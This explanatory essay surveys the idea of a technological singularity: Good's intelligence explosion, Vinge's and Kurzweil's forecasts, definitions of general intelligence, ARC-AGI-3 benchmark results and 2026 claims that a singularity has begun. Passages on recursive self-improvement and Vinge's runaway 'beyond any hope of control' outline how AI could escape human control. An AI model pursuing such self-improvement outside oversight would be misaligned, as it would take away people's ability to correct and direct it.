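# Weak AI and the Technological Singularity: Whether Information Technology Leads There

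## What weak AI, general AI and the singularity are

The technological singularity is a supposed transition in which technological progress accelerates beyond human control or prediction. Most people who expect one think computers will cause it by taking over the work of invention and inventing things, including better computers, faster than people can. Almost everyone agrees that information technology has already changed how people work, trade and fight, but they disagree about where the change is heading and whether existing AI, or the more capable kind that companies are trying to build, could lead to a singularity.

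### The basic terms

Information technology covers computers, networks and software, all AI included. The World Wide Web is an example, and so is a spreadsheet.

A narrow AI system is competent only in a limited range of tasks, however well it does them. The usual example is the chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 but could not have played draughts.

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, including tasks it was not built for. Humans are the only undisputed example of general intelligence. The closest machines are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text. They write essays, pass bar exams and turn plain instructions into computer code, and people disagree about whether the best of them already count as AGI.

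A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every cognitive field. There is no agreed example of this either. Chess programs have outplayed every human for years, but only at chess. *Hyper intelligence*, a reference page from IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body, gives a definition that requires a system to beat people in "virtually all" domains, so a machine that wins only at a limited set of tasks does not qualify.

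"Weak AI" has two meanings. It is commonly used as another name for narrow AI, but the philosopher John Searle used it to mean AI that simulates thought without having a mind. A machine could match people at every task and still be weak in Searle's sense. The claim that weak AI could bring about a singularity can therefore refer to systems of limited range or to systems without minds, and evidence for one version of the claim does not support the other.

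### From von Neumann's remark to Kurzweil's date

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function has no well-defined value. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, illustrates this with the function 1/x. At x = 0.1 it equals 10, at x = 0.001 it equals 1,000, and at x = 0 it has no value. Astrophysicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole, where density becomes infinite in theory and the known laws of physics no longer apply.

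The first recorded use of "singularity" for human history is in an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, his friend for 25 years. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Ulam reports the conversation in a single sentence, without giving a date or mentioning intelligent machines. The wording is his own, although later writers, including Kurzweil, often present it as a quotation from von Neumann.

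Seven years later, the statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Much of the paper is a theory of how the brain stores meaning, since Good thought engineers would need to understand human thought before surpassing it. He guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which looks like a pretty good guess now that artificial neural networks dominate AI.

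Good's best-known passage defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". He said the machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Kurzweil's book reprints the passage without that proviso. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000, but nobody did.

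Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer, combined Good's mechanism with the word "singularity", which Ulam had reported. He had used the phrase "technological singularity" in a 1983 magazine article, but most later writers cite *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In it he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Aware that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for decades, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The later date is now only a few years away.

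Vinge held that there could be no singularity without superhuman minds. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, which Vinge thought was not enough, however fast. He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. The first is a human-like mind running very fast, which he called "weak superhumanity" (a third use of "weak", unrelated to the two above). The second is a mind of a better kind. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which he doubted would reach any human insight even if it ran at enormous speed for a thousand years of dog time. He thought that most speculation dealt with the first kind, but that the second was a better guide to life after a singularity.

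Kurzweil, an inventor who had tracked the falling cost of computing since the 1980s, popularized the idea. In 2005 he defined the singularity more loosely than Vinge had, as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and, by the end of that decade, computers that could pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge conversing with one could not tell it from a person. He placed the singularity around 2045. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he kept that date and wrote that the world was on schedule.

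Vinge and Kurzweil use "singularity" to describe different futures. Vinge imagined a runaway process "beyond any hope of control", with human extinction among the possible results. Kurzweil imagines people merging with their machines, first through implants and eventually through layers of artificial neurons that extend the brain into the cloud, so that the resulting civilisation is still human. He also insists that growth rates stay finite and that the word is a metaphor for how hard the change is to comprehend. *The Prophet*, a review of his 2024 book in The New Republic, describes his singularity as "somewhat hard to pin down by design". The term has since been used even more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was already in the singularity, which he described as one long exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. A person could accept Vinge's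 strict sense of the term and reject Altman's relaxed one, or the reverse.

### Recursive self-improvement

Most versions of the singularity idea since Good depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors and each improvement helps produce the next.

Using computers to design computers does not alone meet this definition. Engineers have done that for decades, but people chose the goals, had most of the ideas and judged the results, so progress still depended on how fast people worked. Kurzweil makes this point in an invented dialogue in his 2005 book. One character objects that machines already help to design machines. Another, Charles Darwin, replies that human designers still guide them, and that machines working at a human level would no longer need that guidance.

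Another of Kurzweil's illustrations shows why closing it might matter. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. One calendar year would be like a millennium to them. They would work on, among other things, making themselves even more intelligent and faster, so the next year would amount to more than a millennium.

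An intelligence explosion is a runaway rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of AI designs a better one, but a loop of self-improvement can exist without running away. Suppose an AI designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the successor manages a 5% gain, the one after that 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. Every generation improves on the last, yet the total never gets much past 21% above the starting point. If the gains hold steady or grow, there is no such ceiling. Some writers do not distinguish these ideas. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for one chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. With the ideas kept separate, observers can check whether AI is helping to build AI without first settling whether the process will run away.

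### Three possible outcomes

Vinge believed in a singularity, but he was unusually willing to describe futures in which he was wrong. His paper sketches early versions of all three outcomes now in dispute.

In a **singularity**, minds greater than human ones drive progress, which includes making still greater minds on ever shorter timescales. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if at all, arrive within a century. Vinge thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it. He said he could offer only analogies for what the world would look like a month or two later, and he compared it to the rise of humankind as seen by other animals.

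**Large change short of a singularity.** Information technology keeps improving and changing work, wealth and power, possibly as thoroughly as farming or the steam engine did. AI with an effect on that scale is called transformative AI, whether or not it is general. But no runaway occurs, and people can still follow and influence what is happening. Vinge described this future in one sentence, writing that without superhuman minds "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

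Large but bounded change would be hard to distinguish from the early stages of a singularity, because it would produce all the symptoms that Vinge listed as signs that one was approaching. These include automation taking over higher and higher levels of work, real technological unemployment, and radical ideas becoming commonplace faster than before.

In a **levelling-off**, the improvement itself slows down and stops. Vinge drew this possibility from a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines, a supercomputer maker, where participants debated how much computing a brain does. Most of them thought that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case the machines of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge reasoned, hardware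 progress might begin to flatten in the early 2000s, because designing new chips would become too complex for people and nobody would have automated the work. The machines would still be very powerful, and he expected that people would see the period as a golden age, but it would also be "an end of progress".

Vinge did not sharply distinguish the glut of riches from the levelling-off; he cites the same book, by the biologist Gunther Stent, for both. The important difference is whether the technology is still improving. A society can spend decades absorbing inventions after the pace of invention has slowed, so daily life might keep changing rapidly for quite a while after the technology levels off.

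### Three proposed routes to a singularity

People who expect a singularity give different accounts of how information technology would lead to one. Many writers hold more than one of these accounts, which overlap but rest on different premises and could be wrong for different reasons.

One account of the singularity, Kurzweil's, starts from growth in computing. Under what he calls the law of accelerating returns, information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. In 2024 he estimated that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing, after inflation, as it had when his 2005 book came out. If this trend continues, he argues, machines will match the raw computing capacity of a brain and then far exceed it, with software for human-level intelligence arriving along the way, partly from study of the brain. Kurzweil uses a parable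 about lily pads that double in number every few days to explain why people fail to see this coming. When the pads cover less than 1% of a lake, its owner feels safe enough to go on holiday. After seven doublings there are 128 times as many pads, and he returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead.

In Good's account, the singularity comes from self-improving general AI. This requires one system good enough at designing AI to build a better one, and the cycle must then keep producing improvements. It does not require computing to keep getting cheaper at any particular rate. The crucial event is the arrival of that first system, whereas in Kurzweil's account the overall trend in computing matters more than any single machine.

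The remaining account needs no general AI, at least at first. Many narrow systems, connected to each other and to their users, might together do what none of them can do alone. Kurzweil pointed out in 2005 that computers were already reading electrocardiograms, landing aircraft and making credit decisions, and that such systems increasingly integrated several types of AI. Two of Vinge's four possible causes of a singularity fit this account. One was large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, and the other was links between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent. His other two causes were superhuman computers and improvements to human biology, the second of which lies mostly outside information technology. He called the combined approach intelligence amplification and thought it was very likely easier than pure AI, because evolution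 has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He believed in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. He suggested allowing teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, and developing software to help groups of people think as a unit. He thought the Internet was the fastest-moving project and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

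## How to tell a narrow system from a general one

Good's route to a singularity needs a general AI, while the route through combined narrow systems does not, at least at first. Comparing them requires some idea of where narrow AI ends and general AI begins. The term "weak AI" doesn't help much because it was originally about minds.

### Searle's weak and strong AI

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, distinguished two views about computers. On the "weak" view, a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers test their hypotheses more precisely. On the "strong" view, a computer running the right program is a mind and literally understands things. Searle had no objection to weak AI and wrote the paper to refute the strong view. People now also use "weak AI" and "strong AI" for kinds of machine.

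His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Suppose a man in a story orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. A reader will say that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could also give such answers, and supporters of strong AI said that it understood the stories.

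Searle answered with a thought experiment, the Chinese room. He imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to others. He recognizes the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story, another questions, and the symbols he hands back answers, but he does not know this. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word of Chinese. Since he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, he concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

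One common reply is that the man is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle responded by imagining that the man memorizes the rules, does every calculation in his head and leaves the room. The man then contains the whole system and still understands no Chinese. A defender can insist that his head now holds two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle thought this begged the question, because the only reason to believe in the Chinese-speaking system is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough to show understanding.

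Philosophers still argue about the Chinese room, but the singularity arguments do not depend on who is right. Suppose the people outside the room pass in a request for a better computer chip and get back a design that works. The chip will run just as fast whether or not anything in the room understood the request. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that can design better machines, whether or not it has a mind. A system that is weak in Searle's sense could therefore be general, or even superintelligent.

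Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfect, so the thought experiment is no evidence that a machine without understanding could answer that well. If real flexibility requires understanding, mindless machines will always fail at some tasks, and people can check that prediction by measuring the machines' performance.

### Defining generality

*The limits of machine intelligence* (Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, 2019) describes general intelligence as the ability to use the same core set of cognitive resources on a wide range of tasks. Counting the tasks a system can do is therefore not enough to show that it is general. A phone with a thousand apps can do a thousand things, but nobody thinks the phone is generally intelligent, because the app that gives directions is no help with editing photographs. On the paper's account, a person is more intelligent than AlphaGo, a program that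 plays the board game Go, because people can apply their abilities to vastly more kinds of task, not because of speed or skill at arithmetic.

The most exact definition comes from two AI researchers, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They boiled expert definitions of intelligence down to a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned that into a formula:

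Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything the agent has seen and done so far. It could be a program or a person.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and never pay out a total reward above 1.
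- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the result, the agent's "universal intelligence".

An environment can be very simple. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, somebody repeatedly tosses two coins, and the player keeps the coins whenever they correctly guess the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

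The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Some such weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. When a test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the right answer is 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

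This definition is hard to use in practice. Nobody can compute K exactly, so any test can only approximate the score. The ranking of agents can also change with the choice of computer used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score well, because much of the brain is specialized for human senses. The weighting is also awkward for studying a singularity. Designing AI is a very complicated task, so it contributes almost nothing to the sum, and a system could become far better at it with little change in its score.

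In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed instead measuring how much skill a system acquires per unit of experience. Skill alone can be misleading, because developers can often increase it by supplying more practice or data. A person who plays chess well after a few hundred games has a learning ability that a program might lack, even if it plays equally well after millions of games.

Two later proposals report more than a single number. "Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems by both breadth and performance. It has five levels of performance (emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman), which apply to narrow and general systems alike. A competent general AI outperforms half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a superhuman one outperforms all of them. A system can be general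 without performing well, and the paper put the chatbots of 2023 in that category. "A Definition of AGI", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores components of human cognition, such as reasoning and memory, separately and adds the results into an overall AGI score. The separate scores can reveal a serious gap that the total would hide.

### Three narrow systems

Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov, as an example of a narrow system. It gets a very high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight in their universal intelligence score, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward anywhere else. They compare it with a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, picks the one that looks best 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. Deep Blue would easily beat this program at chess, but the program gets the higher universal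 intelligence score because it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

Deep Blue is also narrow by Chollet's measure, but for a different reason. It had enormous skill and almost no ability to acquire more. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. On the DeepMind grid, Deep Blue belongs near the top of the narrow side.

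AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is slightly harder to classify because it works on proteins that were not in its training data. It generalizes, but only within one task, and it cannot plan an experiment on the protein. "Narrow" should not be an insult, since a biologist who needs a protein's structure may get more from AlphaFold than from a system that can discuss anything.

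A recommender system, the software that chooses what appears in a social media feed, only predicts what a user will watch or click on, though it can do this across many subjects. TikTok's can work out a user's interests in less than an hour, which is quick learning on Chollet's measure, and it handles cookery, football and politics equally well. But it could not write a recipe or explain the offside rule. Such a system may have very broad effects on society without having broad abilities.

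### GPT-6 Astra and the unfamiliar games

The definitions begin to diverge with large language models. These models plainly do more than one kind of task, but it is still an open question how well they handle tasks that are new to them. Some of the best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, whose benchmarks follow Chollet's approach. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, figure out the goal, learn how the game works and plan a way to win.

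ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. ARC Prize had earlier tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and people can solve all of them. Scores depend on whether a player finishes and how few actions it needs. Earlier in 2026 the best models scored close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

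Astra has two headline scores because ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 62.7% with this harness, using a compact shorthand it devised to record such things as the turn number, its position and the direction it was facing. The Provider Adapter harness adds OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% with those features.

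The gap seems to come mostly from memory. With OpenAI's features switched on, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning-effort setting, including none. With the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. OpenAI had already noticed the effect with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as it explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

The Standard figure is the right one for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a huge jump. But the higher figure seems more relevant for judging what AI systems can do. Nobody tests a person's intelligence by making them forget their reasoning after every move, and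 a singularity would depend on whole working systems, including their memory features.

Astra also learned efficiently. In its maximum-effort run with OpenAI's memory features, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median for people who completed the level. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency. However, the measure counts only experience gained inside a game, and Astra had already learned from a vast amount of training data. People also bring a lifetime of experience, but they have read far less text.

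ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote, as quoted by TNW, that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a set of games tests only a small part of that. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Real work rarely meets these conditions. ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark, before Astra's success, that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

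The other definitions do not settle the matter. Legg and Hutter's formula would surely score Astra far above Deep Blue, but it sets no threshold for calling a system general. Astra belongs on the general side of the DeepMind grid, but its level there depends on which tasks the tester picks.

### Has general AI already arrived?

Seven months before Astra came out, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) had already answered yes. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, they argued that current language models are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard. The four work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they think general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like design or superhuman ability; no person is perfect or competent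 at everything either.

Chen and colleagues then consider increasingly demanding kinds of evidence. The lowest level is ordinary conversation. In one Turing test, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. The next level is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached both levels. A still higher level, making revolutionary scientific discoveries, cannot be a requirement for general intelligence because hardly any humans reach it.

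Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, disputes the claim that AGI has arrived. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that high benchmark scores are poor evidence of general ability, because developers train systems on the benchmarks or on similar material, and performance then falls when conditions change even modestly. They also say that models depend heavily on people to set tasks and correct mistakes, and that the claim relies on a weaker definition of AGI than the original one.

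The most interesting evidence from Quattrociocchi and colleagues concerns how people and models judge the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as a sign that similar answers can come from very different processes, and that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. But unjustified confidence is itself behaviour, and a good enough test would penalize it. They also cite Legg and Hutter for the original standard, but that work supports them only on breadth. It explicitly disregards how a system gets its results, even if the system looks up answers in an impossibly large table.

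In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin argues that a big enough lookup table could handle any typed conversation without being intelligent. The intelligence would belong to whoever filled it in. Maudlin is probably right about the concept, but his example does little to weaken the singularity arguments. Somebody would have to work out the design for a better AI before writing it into the table, so the table could not speed up invention.

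ARC-AGI-3 somewhat weakens the case that Marcus and his co-authors made before Astra existed. Unfamiliar games without instructions are the kind of novelty they said models handled badly. They could fairly reply that the games are one more benchmark, and their point about dependence on people is largely unaffected. Chen and colleagues accept that models mostly act only when a user prompts them, but they compare such a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which needed no goals of its own to give intelligent answers. The comparison is reasonable as a claim about intelligence, but it offers less support to someone who expects an intelligence explosion, because people set the pace of a system that waits for their questions.

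The two camps also disagree about whether learning speed matters. Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took one year. By Chollet's measure, the faster learner is more intelligent, even though the two play equally well.

Much of this dispute is about definitions. Commenters on Daily Nous noticed that Chen and colleagues start from the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but then dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), criticises them for treating "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing. Business leaders can use the term even more loosely. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has said that AGI is here, but according to R&D World he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He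 said there was zero chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia.

### Several scales and no agreed threshold

Everyone in this dispute agrees that a pocket calculator is narrow and a person is general, but there is no sharp line between them and no single scale for comparing systems. Systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do, how well they do them, how much experience they need to learn a new one, and how long they can work without human help. A system can be far along one of these scales and at the bottom of another, as the recommender system is.

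This is a problem for any argument that an intelligence explosion will follow once AGI arrives. If Chen and colleagues are right, AGI had arrived by February 2026, and people were still running AI research. Anyone who accepts their definition therefore has to explain what else an explosion requires, and anyone who wants a stricter one has to explain which extra ability matters and why it would start a runaway process. Nobody can legitimately use the generous definition to show that AGI is here and the strict one to predict what it will do.

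Good's argument can avoid the problem because the threshold it needs is in one skill, designing AI better than people can. That threshold may be fuzzy too, but it is much easier to investigate than generality. It also differs from the threshold for AGI. Most people cannot design an AI system, so a machine could match a typical person at nearly every cognitive task and still be unable to design one. A machine could also become excellent at AI research while remaining worse than a child at many other things.

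## What would count as a singularity

As with "general intelligence", people who disagree about whether the singularity has arrived often mean different things by the word. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings found in the literature. Sandberg saw three main groups among them: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. One of the nine meanings is nearly the opposite of the usual idea, since it defines the singularity as the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down. Another is that progress becomes infinite at a finite date, though Sandberg thought that few people, if any, found this plausible.

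### Three schools that contradict each other

Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on superintelligent AI, had already described these groups as rival schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

Kurzweil belongs to the accelerating change school. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up later advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when human-level AI will arrive.

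Yudkowsky calls Vinge's school the event horizon. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a future with smarter minds will be different in kind. Its strong claim is that this future is completely unpredictable, because predicting a mind requires being at least as smart. For example, a person would have to play chess at Deep Blue's level to know where Deep Blue will move.

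Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is the feedback loop that Good described. Its strong claim is that the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement leads to ten in total, counting itself, before the process dies out, whereas at 1.1 the process keeps growing until something else stops it.

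Yudkowsky points out that the core claims support each other but the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose somebody predicts the computers of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. If smarter-than-human AI arrives before 2099, no such prediction is possible according to Vinge's strong claim. The intelligence explosion school would call the prediction far too low, because the designers will no longer think at the speed of human neurons. Kurzweil's description of life after 2045 has the same problem.

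The strong horizon claim seems the least defensible of the three. A novice playing Deep Blue cannot predict its next move but can confidently predict who will win. Similarly, people might predict that a superintelligence would achieve its goals, or that it still could not send signals faster than light. Kurzweil could make a similar argument, since computing might keep getting cheaper on his predicted schedule even if nobody could say what the computers would do. But this argument would not help him against the intelligence explosion school, which disputes that schedule.

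Each sense can also occur without the others. Sandberg describes an economic model in which supply and demand repeatedly reset a product's price. For some supply and demand curves, the price becomes chaotic and small uncertainties grow until forecasts are worthless, with no superhuman minds involved. He also describes a "linear takeover", in which machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year while human intelligence stays constant. People barely notice differences between machines far less intelligent than themselves, so the machines seem to leap past human level even though their progress is steady.

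### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Accelerating" can describe very different kinds of growth. In exponential growth, a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to its size:

dx/dt = kx

If x starts at 1 and k is 0.02 per year, then x = e^(0.02t). x grows by about 2% a year and doubles every 35 years forever.

In the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth, the rate is proportional to the square of x:

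dx/dt = kx²

With the same starting values, x also begins by growing at 2% a year, but the percentage now rises with x, reaching 4% when x is 2. The solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.02t), which reaches 2 in year 25, 4 after another 12.5 years and 8 after another 6.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the times add up to 50 years, when the formula divides by zero.

| Year | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
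|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 37.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 43.75 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.72 | no value |

After ten years the curves differ by only about 2%, so somebody with slightly noisy data could not tell which one they were on.

Both equations are cases of dx/dt = gx^φ, which Sandberg uses to compare models of growing knowledge. If φ is 1, x grows exponentially. If φ is above 1, x reaches infinity at a finite date. If φ is below 1, x still grows, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With φ at one half and the same starting values, the first three doublings take 41, 59 and 83 years.

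x can stay finite at every date even if its doubling time keeps shrinking. If successive doublings took one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time would grow without limit. Kurzweil's mathematical model behaves roughly like this. Knowledge and technology drive each other in the model, which alone would give ordinary exponential growth, but computing resources also grow exponentially on their own, so the growth rate rises too. Sandberg objects that it is unclear why greater knowledge would not make those resources grow faster. With any such feedback, Kurzweil's model would also reach infinity at a finite date.

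Yudkowsky argued in 1996 that AI research might produce hyperbolic growth. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AIs running on those computers take over the research. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, and that experiments and chip factories speed up along with the AIs.

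### Why no physical quantity becomes infinite

Infinitely many computers would need infinite matter and energy. Sandberg notes that even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light could reach only a volume that grows with the cube of time, which both exponential and hyperbolic growth would eventually outrun. Physics also limits how much information an object can hold, to around 10^43 bits for one that weighs one kilogram and measures about a metre. A real quantity growing hyperbolically must therefore leave the curve before the date when the curve reaches infinity.

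The formula can still be useful. Sandberg compares it to theories of gravity, which also give infinities in some situations. Physicists take these infinities as a sign that the theory does not apply there, and they still use it everywhere else. Similarly, a growth model can fit the past and the near future well, but the pattern must break by the date at which the model predicts infinite growth.

World population, for example, fitted a hyperbolic curve well for much of history, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. By the 1970s growth no longer followed the curve, as people had fewer children, and when the date came there were a little over eight billion people. The curve correctly implied that the pattern would end, but not whether it would end in a catastrophe, a leap into some new kind of growth or, as happened, a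 slowdown.

### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) uses "singularity" in the strict sense of an infinite change in an observable quantity in finite time. He also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources.

He imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If faster computers speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants will not notice, because their clocks, conversations and thoughts all keep pace with each other. They could tell only by looking out at the real world, which would seem to slow down. If the extra computing is used to add inhabitants instead, none of them gets smarter, although the society may produce more inventions per year.

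People outside would see the society speed up until they could no longer follow it. For a while they could record events and replay them in slow motion, but eventually even that would fail. The activity might look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from it. Hutter concludes that perhaps nobody, inside or outside the society, could observe an intelligence explosion.

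That conclusion holds only if the surroundings are inside the computer too. Software researchers who worked on real chips and real medicines would soon notice that they had sped up, because they would have to wait for factories and laboratories. Hutter also considers a mind that speeds up relative to its surroundings. It can think longer about each observation and make better decisions, but there may be a limit to how much it can learn by thinking harder about the same information.

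Hutter also shows how a choice of scale can create a singularity. If a perfect chess program has an intelligence of 1, and real programs improve steadily from 0 towards 1, there is no explosion. But if the score is defined as 1/(1 − intelligence), the same programs, playing the same moves, have scores that go to infinity. A steep rise in a graph of AI performance may therefore be due more to the scale than to the machines.

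### The claims of 2026

Elon Musk posted in January that "2026 is the year of Singularity" (Fair Observer, *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*). On 22 July he replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post about recent advances in AI (Fortune, 2026). He did not define the word in either post. He cited AI's achievements in mathematics and computer science, which are evidence of rapid progress. His claim could be true if "singularity" means accelerating change, but achievements alone do not show that progress is accelerating.

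Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was more cautious. In May he said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity" and described current AI agents as a dress rehearsal, according to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*. He was predicting a singularity, so his claim could prove true in any of the senses of the term, and nothing that has happened so far could refute it.

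Altman made his claim on a podcast released on 25 July. His description of the singularity as one long exponential curve without a tipping point makes the claim hard to defend, because an exponential curve has the same doubling time at every point, including 1990. If being on such a curve is enough, the world has been in the singularity for decades. Altman had been more careful in a 2025 essay, where he described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said it was not the same as an AI autonomously updating its own code. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that even Altman believes the threshold has been passed, pointing out that Altman had recently said AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

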